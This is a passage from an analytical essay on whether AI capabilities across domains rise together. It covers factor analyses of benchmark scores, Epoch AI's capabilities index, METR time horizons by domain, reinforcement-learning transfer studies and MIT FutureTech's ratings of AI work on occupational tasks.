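With twelve tests and a correlation of 0.73, the share is about 75%, compared with about 8% if there were no correlation. *Factor analysis* is a closely related method that excludes variation specific to a single test, so its percentages are only roughly comparable with these.

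### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence against a single factor in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Larger models tended to score higher on all three, but models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. The sample of models was small for so many tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the scores rather poorly.

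Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models that remained after they removed near-copies from nearly 3,900 on a public leaderboard. The average correlation between scores on 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. But nine of the 12 tests came from the MMLU exam and none measured spatial ability, and the researchers acknowledge that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor.

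Neither study could say much about training compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, examined 77 pretrained models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built to the same recipe. One component explained nearly 80% of the variance in their scores, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

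S = θ · log C + ν

S is a model's score on the component and C is its training compute. θ is how much a model family's score rises with each tenfold increase in compute, and ν is the family's starting point. If two families both gain one unit per tenfold increase but one starts half a unit ahead, the other needs about three times as much compute to match it. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions, using only simple benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5.

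This is the most direct evidence so far that more pretraining raises many abilities together, and it suggests that they rise gradually. But most model families come in only a few sizes, and a straight line can easily fit so few points.

Newer analyses mostly confirm the strong first factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to it and finds up to two further components larger than random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately. The last two analyses are not fully independent, because both use scores from the same leaderboard, run by Artificial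 Analysis.

*JE-IRT* (2025), by contrast, found that 112 models differed along many dimensions when it placed them in a mathematical space according to their answers to individual questions. Two models with the same average score in medicine may fail different questions, which the average doesn't show. A strong general factor among benchmark averages therefore doesn't mean that a model's success on one particular job predicts its success on another.

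### The effect of time and size

Newer and larger models are better at almost everything, so a sample that mixes old and new, or small and large, will show high correlations even if the skills have little to do with one another. Suppose twelve skills all improve equally from one generation of models to the next, with a standard deviation of 20 points between generations. Within a generation, each model's strengths are unrelated and vary by 10 points. The correlation between any two skills is then

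20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 0.80

and the first component accounts for 82% of the variance, about as much as in the real studies. Yet someone who compared models from a single generation would find no general factor at all.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Rank correlation compares only the order in which benchmarks place the models. Epoch AI warns that including models of very different ability can raise these correlations. Some of the benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2.

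Correcting for release date and model size weakens the factor but doesn't remove it. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the leading factor. Subtracting the trend over time cut the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 language and reasoning tasks. Subtracting the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, still about as high as in people.

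Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for model size. That factor explained 72% of the common variance in the raw scores. A statistical model that included size and an S-shaped relation between ability and score instead had three sizeable factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But including only the S-shaped relation gave almost the same split, so the change seems to come mainly from how the scores are scaled. This is a reason not to take the number of factors in any one study too literally.

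The factor may also be getting weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) divided models by period and compared them on four benchmarks. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one component explained 92% of the variance. A strong factor can therefore appear even among models released within a year of each other, though these models still differed greatly in ability. The share fell to 80% over the next six months and to 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise, some in long chains of reasoning and others in broad recall. However, the 64% figure is based on only four models, and with so few, the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

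The shared rise over time is the simultaneous gain that the takeoff argument starts from, so it is not simply an error to correct, and the harder problem is to explain it.

### One deep ability or many separate efforts

Benchmark scores could rise together because one ability underlies them all or because developers work on everything at once, and the scores look much the same either way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the first explanation "deep" and the second "contingent". If the deep explanation is right, a developer who improves the underlying ability gets better performance in law, medicine and programming together. If the contingent explanation is right, each skill takes its own data and effort, but customers want all of them and developers can afford to supply them.

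In Epoch AI's data, the general component explained only about half the variance, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied. Epoch AI also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance, on which models scored high if they were good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A colleague therefore described the component as "Claude", and the essay calls it "Claudiness".

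Anthropic focused on programming and other multi-step work, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. This is mild evidence for the contingent explanation. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, is stronger evidence, although training on such data might still improve other skills.

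The two explanations lead to different expectations about takeoff. If one deep ability explains the shared gains, a breakthrough in it would raise performance even on work that nobody has tested. If separate efforts explain them, the essay argues, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Law and medicine would then improve together only while developers kept funding work on both, and a leap in one would give no reason to expect a leap in the other.

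A good test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers have never trained for. If scores on it followed the general component, the deep explanation would gain support. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. Developers also train towards the popular benchmarks, which makes the scores rise together whether or not the underlying skills do.

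Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do for a living. An examiner can mark a mathematics problem in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether someone managed a hospital ward well or chose the right research project. Zhu included four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work or tasks with many steps, and they did not form a separate factor. This suggests that the general factor extends somewhat beyond exam questions, but it can't show that the factor extends to work nobody has found a way to score.

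### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a single dimension summarizes models' abilities well enough, and uses it to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, it links 41 benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one of them. For example, if an old model and a newer one were both tested on benchmark 1, and the newer one and the latest model were both tested on benchmark 2, the overlaps put all three models and both benchmarks on one scale.

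Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α · (C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, and the slope α determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A steady rise in the index can look sudden on one benchmark and slow on another. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A 15-point gain in the index takes a model from 20% to about 85% on ARC-AGI, but from 20% to only about 45% on WeirdML.

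GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by about 25 in the next 21. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by about 90% around April 2024, to roughly 15 points a year. Its September 2026 update puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year.

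An abrupt takeoff would look more like a single release gaining 50 points, which is more than three years' progress at the recent rate. No such jump appears in the record, where progress sped up once and has been roughly steady since. The method doesn't assume steady progress, because Epoch AI calculates the scores without using release dates or compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting rapid accelerations as one of the method's uses. A large jump should therefore be visible as long as some benchmarks are still hard enough to register it. A jump by a specialised system might be missed, because such a system can score low despite being very capable in its own field, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

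The steadiness depends partly on the choice of scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A steady fifteen points a year on the index could therefore mean growing or shrinking gains in what AI can do for its users.

The index also can't show whether law, mathematics and programming are improving at the same rate. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering, but it scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains. These versions can show that one family of models is unusually good at mathematics, or that ability in a field made a single jump, but not that one field has improved faster than another for years.

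### Why correlated scores don't mean simultaneous crossing

A general factor describes how models compare with one another and is calculated without human scores. It therefore doesn't show whether AI will reach human level in several fields at once, which depends on how models compare with people.

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each test score rises in a straight line. The table shows four of the seven releases, with an invented score for a human professional in the last row:

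| | Law | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 54 | 50 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 55 | 30 |
| Year 5 | 78 | 70 | 60 |
| Year 7 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Human professional | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of 1, and a single general factor explains all the variance. Yet AI reaches the professional's level in law in year 2, in medicine in year 5 and in programming in year 7. If professionals instead scored 60 in law, 55 in medicine and 30 in programming, AI would reach their level in all three fields in year 2, with the same models, correlations and general factor.

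The reason is that correlation ignores where each test starts and how fast its scores rise. If G is general ability and the score on a test is a + b · G, then AI matches a professional who scores H when

G = (H − a) ÷ b

If G is 0 in year 1 and rises by one unit a year, the law test requires a G of 1, the medicine test 4 and the programming test 6. If each unit also takes one order of magnitude of effective compute, these three tests alone make the compute window five orders of magnitude wide. Even if a general factor explains 100% of the variance, the window can be any width.

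AI can also reach human level in several fields at the same time without any general factor. If one company releases a model that matches lawyers but can't program, and in the same month another releases one that matches programmers but knows no law, AI reaches human level in both fields at once, even though the two skills are negatively correlated across those models.

A strong general factor makes it easier to predict when models will match professionals in each field. A forecaster who knows how professionals score on each test and how quickly general ability is rising can estimate every date from the same trend. The estimates depend on accurate human scores, and a person's pattern of strengths can be very different from a model's. A model may recall more specialist medicine than most doctors but still fail visual puzzles that most adults find easy.

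## The order in which domains reach human level

Programs overtook the best human players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Engineers wrote a separate program for each game, and the three milestones spanned about twenty years. One training run now improves a model at law, medicine and programming at once, so models could reach human level in those fields much closer together.

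### Which people AI has to match

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that scores above the median matches at least half of them, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone in the sample. A system could reach either level without matching a professional. Most adults can't draft a merger contract, so AI could beat the median adult at contract law and still be useless to a law firm.

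The date when AI reaches human level can shift by years depending on which human percentile is the benchmark. If ability follows a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the median. Redwood Research roughly estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises AI ability by one human standard deviation. If effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, AI would take about 23 months to get from the median to the 99th percentile.

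The time between AI matching an average person and matching the best expert varies by field because human skill varies much more in some fields than in others. On the plastic surgery exam, where trainees' scores were close together, one generation of models was enough to overtake nearly all of them. Chess players differ so much in skill that programs could beat casual players decades before they could beat the world champion. The order in which domains reach human level can therefore depend on whether AI is compared with an average person or the best expert.

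### How METR compares domains

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR timed professionals on software and research tasks, then recorded which of those tasks the models could complete.

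For other domains METR ran almost no new experiments. It chose nine existing benchmarks with public scores, estimated how long their tasks take people, and fitted a curve of this form:

p = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. When only a benchmark's overall score is available, METR sets β to 0.6, its average on the software tasks, and searches for the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose half of a test's tasks take people 10 minutes and half take 80, guessing never works, and a model scores 60%. A horizon of 50 minutes fits, because the model would then complete about 80% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones.

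By this method, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Those horizons were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, two tests of computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling the length of its drives without human intervention about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

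Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives an example of this unevenness. At the time, models could often complete programming tasks that take people an hour, but the best systems completed only a little over 40% of the computer-use tasks in OSWorld. People complete about 73% of those tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds.

METR calls any single benchmark's result noisy, and many of the human times are guesses. Waymo's cars are probably far ahead of Tesla's, so the driving figures may not represent the best systems. Video length hardly affects how often models succeed at answering questions about videos, so METR doesn't calculate a horizon for those questions. The biggest omission is most of the economy. These benchmarks test few of the main skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

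### Turning a gap into months

If two domains improve at the same rate but one has a longer horizon, the other reaches any given horizon later by

lag = D · log₂(R)

D is the doubling time and R is the ratio between the horizons. With a ratio of 50 and a doubling time of four months, the lag is about 23 months, close to METR's estimate of two years for computer use.

Suppose a job needs an eight-hour horizon, and the horizons for software and computer use both double three times a year, without sudden jumps. Software, starting from 100 minutes in March 2025, would reach eight hours in December 2025. Computer use, starting from two minutes in the same month, would reach eight hours around November 2027. Driving would fall further behind software each year, because its horizon would gain only 0.6 doublings a year.

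Faster progress shortens the lag even if the ratio stays the same. With a seven-month doubling time, computer use would be more than three years behind software, and with a three-month doubling time it would be about 17 months behind.

Jobs also differ in how reliable the worker has to be. With β at 0.6, the horizon at 80% success is about a fifth of the horizon at 50%, and the horizon at 99% is about 200 times shorter. At a four-month doubling time, AI would reach a given horizon about 31 months later at 99% success than at 50%. The 99% figures extend the curve well beyond what METR has measured, and METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to estimate them. But the calculation shows that AI could become good enough for brainstorming in one field years before it is good enough to pay invoices unsupervised.

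### Where METR's main series runs out

METR's main series covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The values for the first four models in this table come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
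| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The series passed eight hours around the turn of 2026, close to the December date in the example. METR's January table implies that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum commentary, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute spending.

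Measured time horizons depend on the tasks used. METR's earlier task set gave GPT-5 a horizon of 137 minutes, and changing the tasks raised that figure by more than half. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to a quarter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and METR has too few tasks long enough for the strongest models to fail. The series therefore can't show whether the best models are still improving at the same rate.

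METR's comparison with people is also less demanding than it sounds. The professionals it timed had about five years' experience on average but were new to the tasks. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who work more slowly than someone who already knows the project.

### What newer tests show

Other tests still show large differences between kinds of work:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | People |
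|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | — |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract visual puzzles | — | 85%, GPT-5.5, 2026 | — |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | under 1%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 100% |
| SPACE (subset), spatial reasoning | 43.8%, GPT-4o, May 2024 | 70.8%, GPT-5, August 2025 | 88.9% |
| MindCube, spatial memory | 38.8%, GPT-4o | 59.7%, GPT-5 | above both models |

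The mathematics results come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Most adults would score close to zero on the test it covers, so AI had probably passed the median person by the time the test launched. In ARC-AGI-3, players must work out the rules of a game without instructions. People can solve all the games, but *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that every leading model scored under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. AI therefore passed ordinary people at very hard mathematics well before it could play simple new games.

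ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The same model scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Both tests are meant to measure abstract reasoning, but only ARC-AGI-3 requires the model to explore and adapt. Anyone who used ARC-AGI-2 alone to date the arrival of human-level reasoning would have been badly misled.

Small changes to a test can also change when models reach human level on it. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 in June 2026 and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so scores from before and after the correction aren't strictly comparable. Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9%, nearly matching people, on the same day with one that used context-management features designed by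 OpenAI.

The perception scores are older. SPACE scores rose by 27 points in 15 months, and at that rate models would have reached the human average around June 2026. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports less progress on IntPhys 2, where the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video are physically possible.

### A profile of ten abilities

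Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis of human tests. Each ability is worth 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
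| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven of the ten scores rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is a broad simultaneous gain. But the scores also became slightly more uneven, as their standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points. GPT-5 reached full marks in two abilities while still scoring zero in another.

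The total score can mislead, as the paper acknowledges, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. The equal weights are also a choice. The paper measures ordinary human abilities rather than professional skill, so its scores don't directly predict which jobs AI can do.

More than a year after GPT-5's release, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gives scores only for these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reuses the paper's scores. Newer models would probably do better, but nobody can infer the current profile from these figures. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

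### Whether the gaps are narrowing

The evidence is mixed on whether the gaps between domains are closing. METR's data suggest a roughly constant gap in ability between software and computer use, and a growing one between software and driving. The ten abilities also became slightly more uneven between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that gaps can close quickly, because models went from almost nothing to 62.7% in less than six months on a task that had seemed to be a special weakness.

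Benchmarks can also make a gap appear to close when it hasn't. Once a model scores nearly 100% in mathematics, its score can't show much further improvement, while scores in weaker areas can still rise. The selection of benchmarks that Finnveden noticed is a problem here too, and METR suspects that this selection biases its own sample towards domains with fast progress.

METR had very few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. Those domains matter most for the width of the compute window.

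### Why some domains come first

Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer. A program can compare a model's solution to an equation with the correct one thousands of times an hour, but nobody can check as quickly whether a contract will protect a client in a dispute five years from now. METR notes that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes it easier to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning than performance on real work.

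Training data are also unevenly distributed across domains. The internet contains a great deal of code and mathematics but few records of how a nurse notices that a patient is getting worse. More pretraining on the same kind of text can't make up for the missing records, as Barnett's transfer gaps suggest.

A model with weak long-term memory can still solve a self-contained mathematics problem, but it will struggle to manage the same client for a year. Developers usually stop updating a model's weights after training, so it doesn't learn from its work as an employee does. Users can put notes or whole codebases into the prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists learning on the job among the demands of real work. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most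 of the other gaps, but think continual learning needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

The roboticist Hans Moravec offered a more general explanation in the 1980s. He observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts well than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move, which became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent, so people find the older skills easy and don't notice how complicated they are.

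In a sample of failed OSWorld attempts, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they receive the puzzles as text, which suggests that their visual perception is weaker than their reasoning.

But scarce training data would often produce the same order, and GPT-5's hearing scores support that explanation. Although hearing is an ancient skill, GPT-5 got full marks for speech recognition and none for rhythm. Developers have vast amounts of transcribed speech to train on and probably far less labelled rhythm data. If data are the main obstacle, an old skill can improve quickly once someone collects enough data for it.

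### Whether reinforcement learning transfers

The argument from simultaneous gains relies on training in one subject improving performance in others. The argument weakens if developers get more of their progress from reinforcement learning and its benefits stay within the subject they train on.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects used for that training and fell by 3.19 points in others. One programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other subjects. The researchers also trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems of a different kind. Training on mathematics or code improved results in the other, but didn't reliably improve them in law, finance or medicine. Training on those less structured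 subjects did improve results in mathematics and code.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found much broader transfer. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts at a time. Training on mathematics problems with an automatic answer checker raised its score on a mathematics test from 72% to 80%, and its score at writing short programs from 59% to 83%. Training on ordinary conversation prompts with a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, raised both scores almost exactly as much.

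By contrast, the model's win rate on a test of open-ended conversation, judged by another language model, rose from 4% to 30% after the mathematics training and to 61% after the conversation training. An earlier project that used 46 times as many checkable prompts also reached only about 30%.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from their different starting models. Yin and colleagues mainly used a model fresh from pretraining, and about 1,000 prompts were enough for most of its gains in mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning may mostly have taught it to use abilities it already had, which would explain why the subject hardly mattered. Hu and colleagues chose models that had already been through some post-training, so the easy shared gains may have been gone. The strongest commercial models get far more reinforcement learning than the models in either study, so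 Hu and colleagues' narrower result may be the better guide to them, although both groups studied only small models.

How far gains spread to other domains also depends on the training method and the subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning carried their gains into other tasks much better than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often got worse at other tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on mathematics helped every other subject tested, while training on those subjects did little for mathematics or slightly harmed it. SQL, a language for querying databases, benefited little from training on other subjects, and the accuracy the researchers could guarantee on it after such training stayed below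 13%.

Pretraining gives models a broad base, but reinforcement learning can improve them more in some fields than in others. Developers may be able to limit this imbalance by training on several subjects at once. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics problems with conversation prompts and used one reward model for both, the model kept its gains in mathematics and got most of the improvement in conversation.

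## Tests on work from many occupations

The benchmarks METR compared cover few of the main skills used in nursing or management. Three newer projects base their tests on jobs instead, and people with experience of the work judge what AI produces. Their results differ widely. In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test and 6% of the projects in another.

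### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, is the broadest of the three. The researchers started with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides occupations into 18,786 tasks. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 63% of tasks on which a language model might save a worker at least 10% of the time needed, then had GPT-5 write short, self-contained examples of each. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 of these tasks.

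The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. For each example, a person with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five models' answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer unedited as minimally sufficient, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Of more than 60,000 ratings, 60% were 7 or higher, 49.7% were 8 or higher and 27% were 9.

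On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate at the minimal standard rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success on five-minute tasks and on 24-hour tasks rose at similar rates, between 8 and 10 percentage points a year. If the trend continues, the models will succeed on 88–97% of attempts by 2030, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues consider this an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

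### How success changes with task length

The study fits a logistic curve to the ratings:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(α + β · log₁₀ T)))

T is the number of minutes a person needs for the task, α sets the overall height of the curve, and β determines how much success changes when a task gets ten times longer. With all models pooled, α is 1.02 and β is −0.27. The curve gives a success rate of 68% on a ten-minute task, 62% on a 100-minute task and 55% on a 1,000-minute task (about two days' work).

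Mertens and colleagues call this flat pattern a *rising tide*. They contrast it with a *crashing wave*, in which AI fails at almost all tasks longer than a certain length and each new model raises that limit. Workers whose tasks are just over the limit would see AI go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding in a short time, whereas in a rising tide its success rate would climb over several years.

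Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The curve's slope was −0.27 for the best models of 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those of 2025. By contrast, larger models' lead over smaller ones was greatest on short tasks and shrank as tasks got longer. The slope was −0.32 for models with more than 100 billion parameters and −0.23 for smaller ones. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training, such as reinforcement learning, in how to combine the parts.

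That matters for the argument from pretraining because newer models usually have better data, algorithms and post-training as well as more compute. Comparing a larger model with a smaller one from the same period is closer to a test of scale alone, and in that comparison scale didn't improve everything equally.

The overall result fits the second of the four combinations, in which tasks improve together but gradually. But it doesn't rule out jumps on individual tasks, because jumps at scattered times would also average out to a smooth rise.

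### Waves along task length, not across fields

In this study, "waves" and "tides" describe how AI success varies with task length. A flat curve means that AI does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, but that alone doesn't show whether law and medicine will reach human level together. If AI completed 90% of medical tasks and 10% of legal ones at every length, both curves would be flat, yet the two fields would reach human level years apart. If both fields had curves that fell steeply at the same task lengths, they would reach human level together, and success at any given length would rise suddenly.

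The better evidence on staggering is the success rate in each of O\*NET's 22 job families, some of which appear here:

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

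The whole range is 19 points, or about two years' progress at the recent rate. Newer models also improved by broadly similar amounts in most families. This evidence suggests that progress is only modestly staggered between fields.

But the order is odd. Repair work ranks first because the study includes only tasks that a written answer can complete, such as explaining a fault, not the repair itself. Healthcare scores higher than computing, although programming is one of AI's strongest subjects on most benchmarks. The computing tasks were on average about five times as long as the healthcare tasks, which accounts for roughly half of the gap on the fitted curve. Differences in how strict the raters were may account for some of the rest. People judged work from their own occupation, so the low score in law could reflect strict lawyers as well as weak answers.

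### Why METR's curve is steeper

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data on software and research tasks and got a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, four times as steep as their own. If a model succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length, their own slope implies a success rate of 53% on tasks ten times longer and 47% on tasks a hundred times longer. The slope fitted to METR's data implies 34% and 15%. METR's own average slope for individual models is steeper still, at 0.6 per doubling, or about 2 per tenfold increase.

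They checked several possible explanations for the difference. METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones barely changed the slope, which became −0.99. Errors in the reported task lengths would flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. Mixing strong and weak models could also flatten it, but nearly all the curves for individual models were flat too.

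The kind of work is a more likely reason. METR's tasks usually have a definite right result, and one mistake can ruin a long one. In the MIT study's theoretical model, the number of steps that must all succeed is

N = N₀ · T^γ

N₀ is a constant, and γ determines how quickly the number of critical steps grows as tasks get longer. If γ is 1, a task ten times longer has ten times as many critical steps. If γ is 0.25, it has only 1.8 times as many, and the slope is a quarter as steep, other things being equal. A low γ is plausible for office work. A ten-hour report has many more paragraphs than a one-hour memo, but only a few are so important that a manager would reject the whole report over an error in one of them.

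The survey's format may also have flattened the curve. Raters judged even a 20-hour job from a description of about 150 words and an answer of no more than 700. An answer that short can't contain everything a person would produce in 20 hours, so long jobs may have looked about as easy as short ones. Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit could also have lowered scores on long tasks, which would have made the curve steeper. They doubt the limit mattered much, because 84% of answers were under 600 words.

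Because the slope is nearly flat, a small rise in success rates greatly increases the task length that models can handle at a given success rate. That length doubled every 2.7 months in the study, compared with METR's doubling time of about four months, but the shorter doubling time doesn't mean that success rates rose faster. A year's progress on the MIT trend raises a task's success rate from 50% to about 59%, while three doublings in a year on the steeper slope would raise it from 50% to about 73%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

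### What a passing score means

"Minimally sufficient" is a low bar. A firm that wanted work better than its average employee's would have accepted only 27% of the answers. Raters also saw just the finished text, so they could judge whether a letter to a client read well, but not what happened when the client received it.

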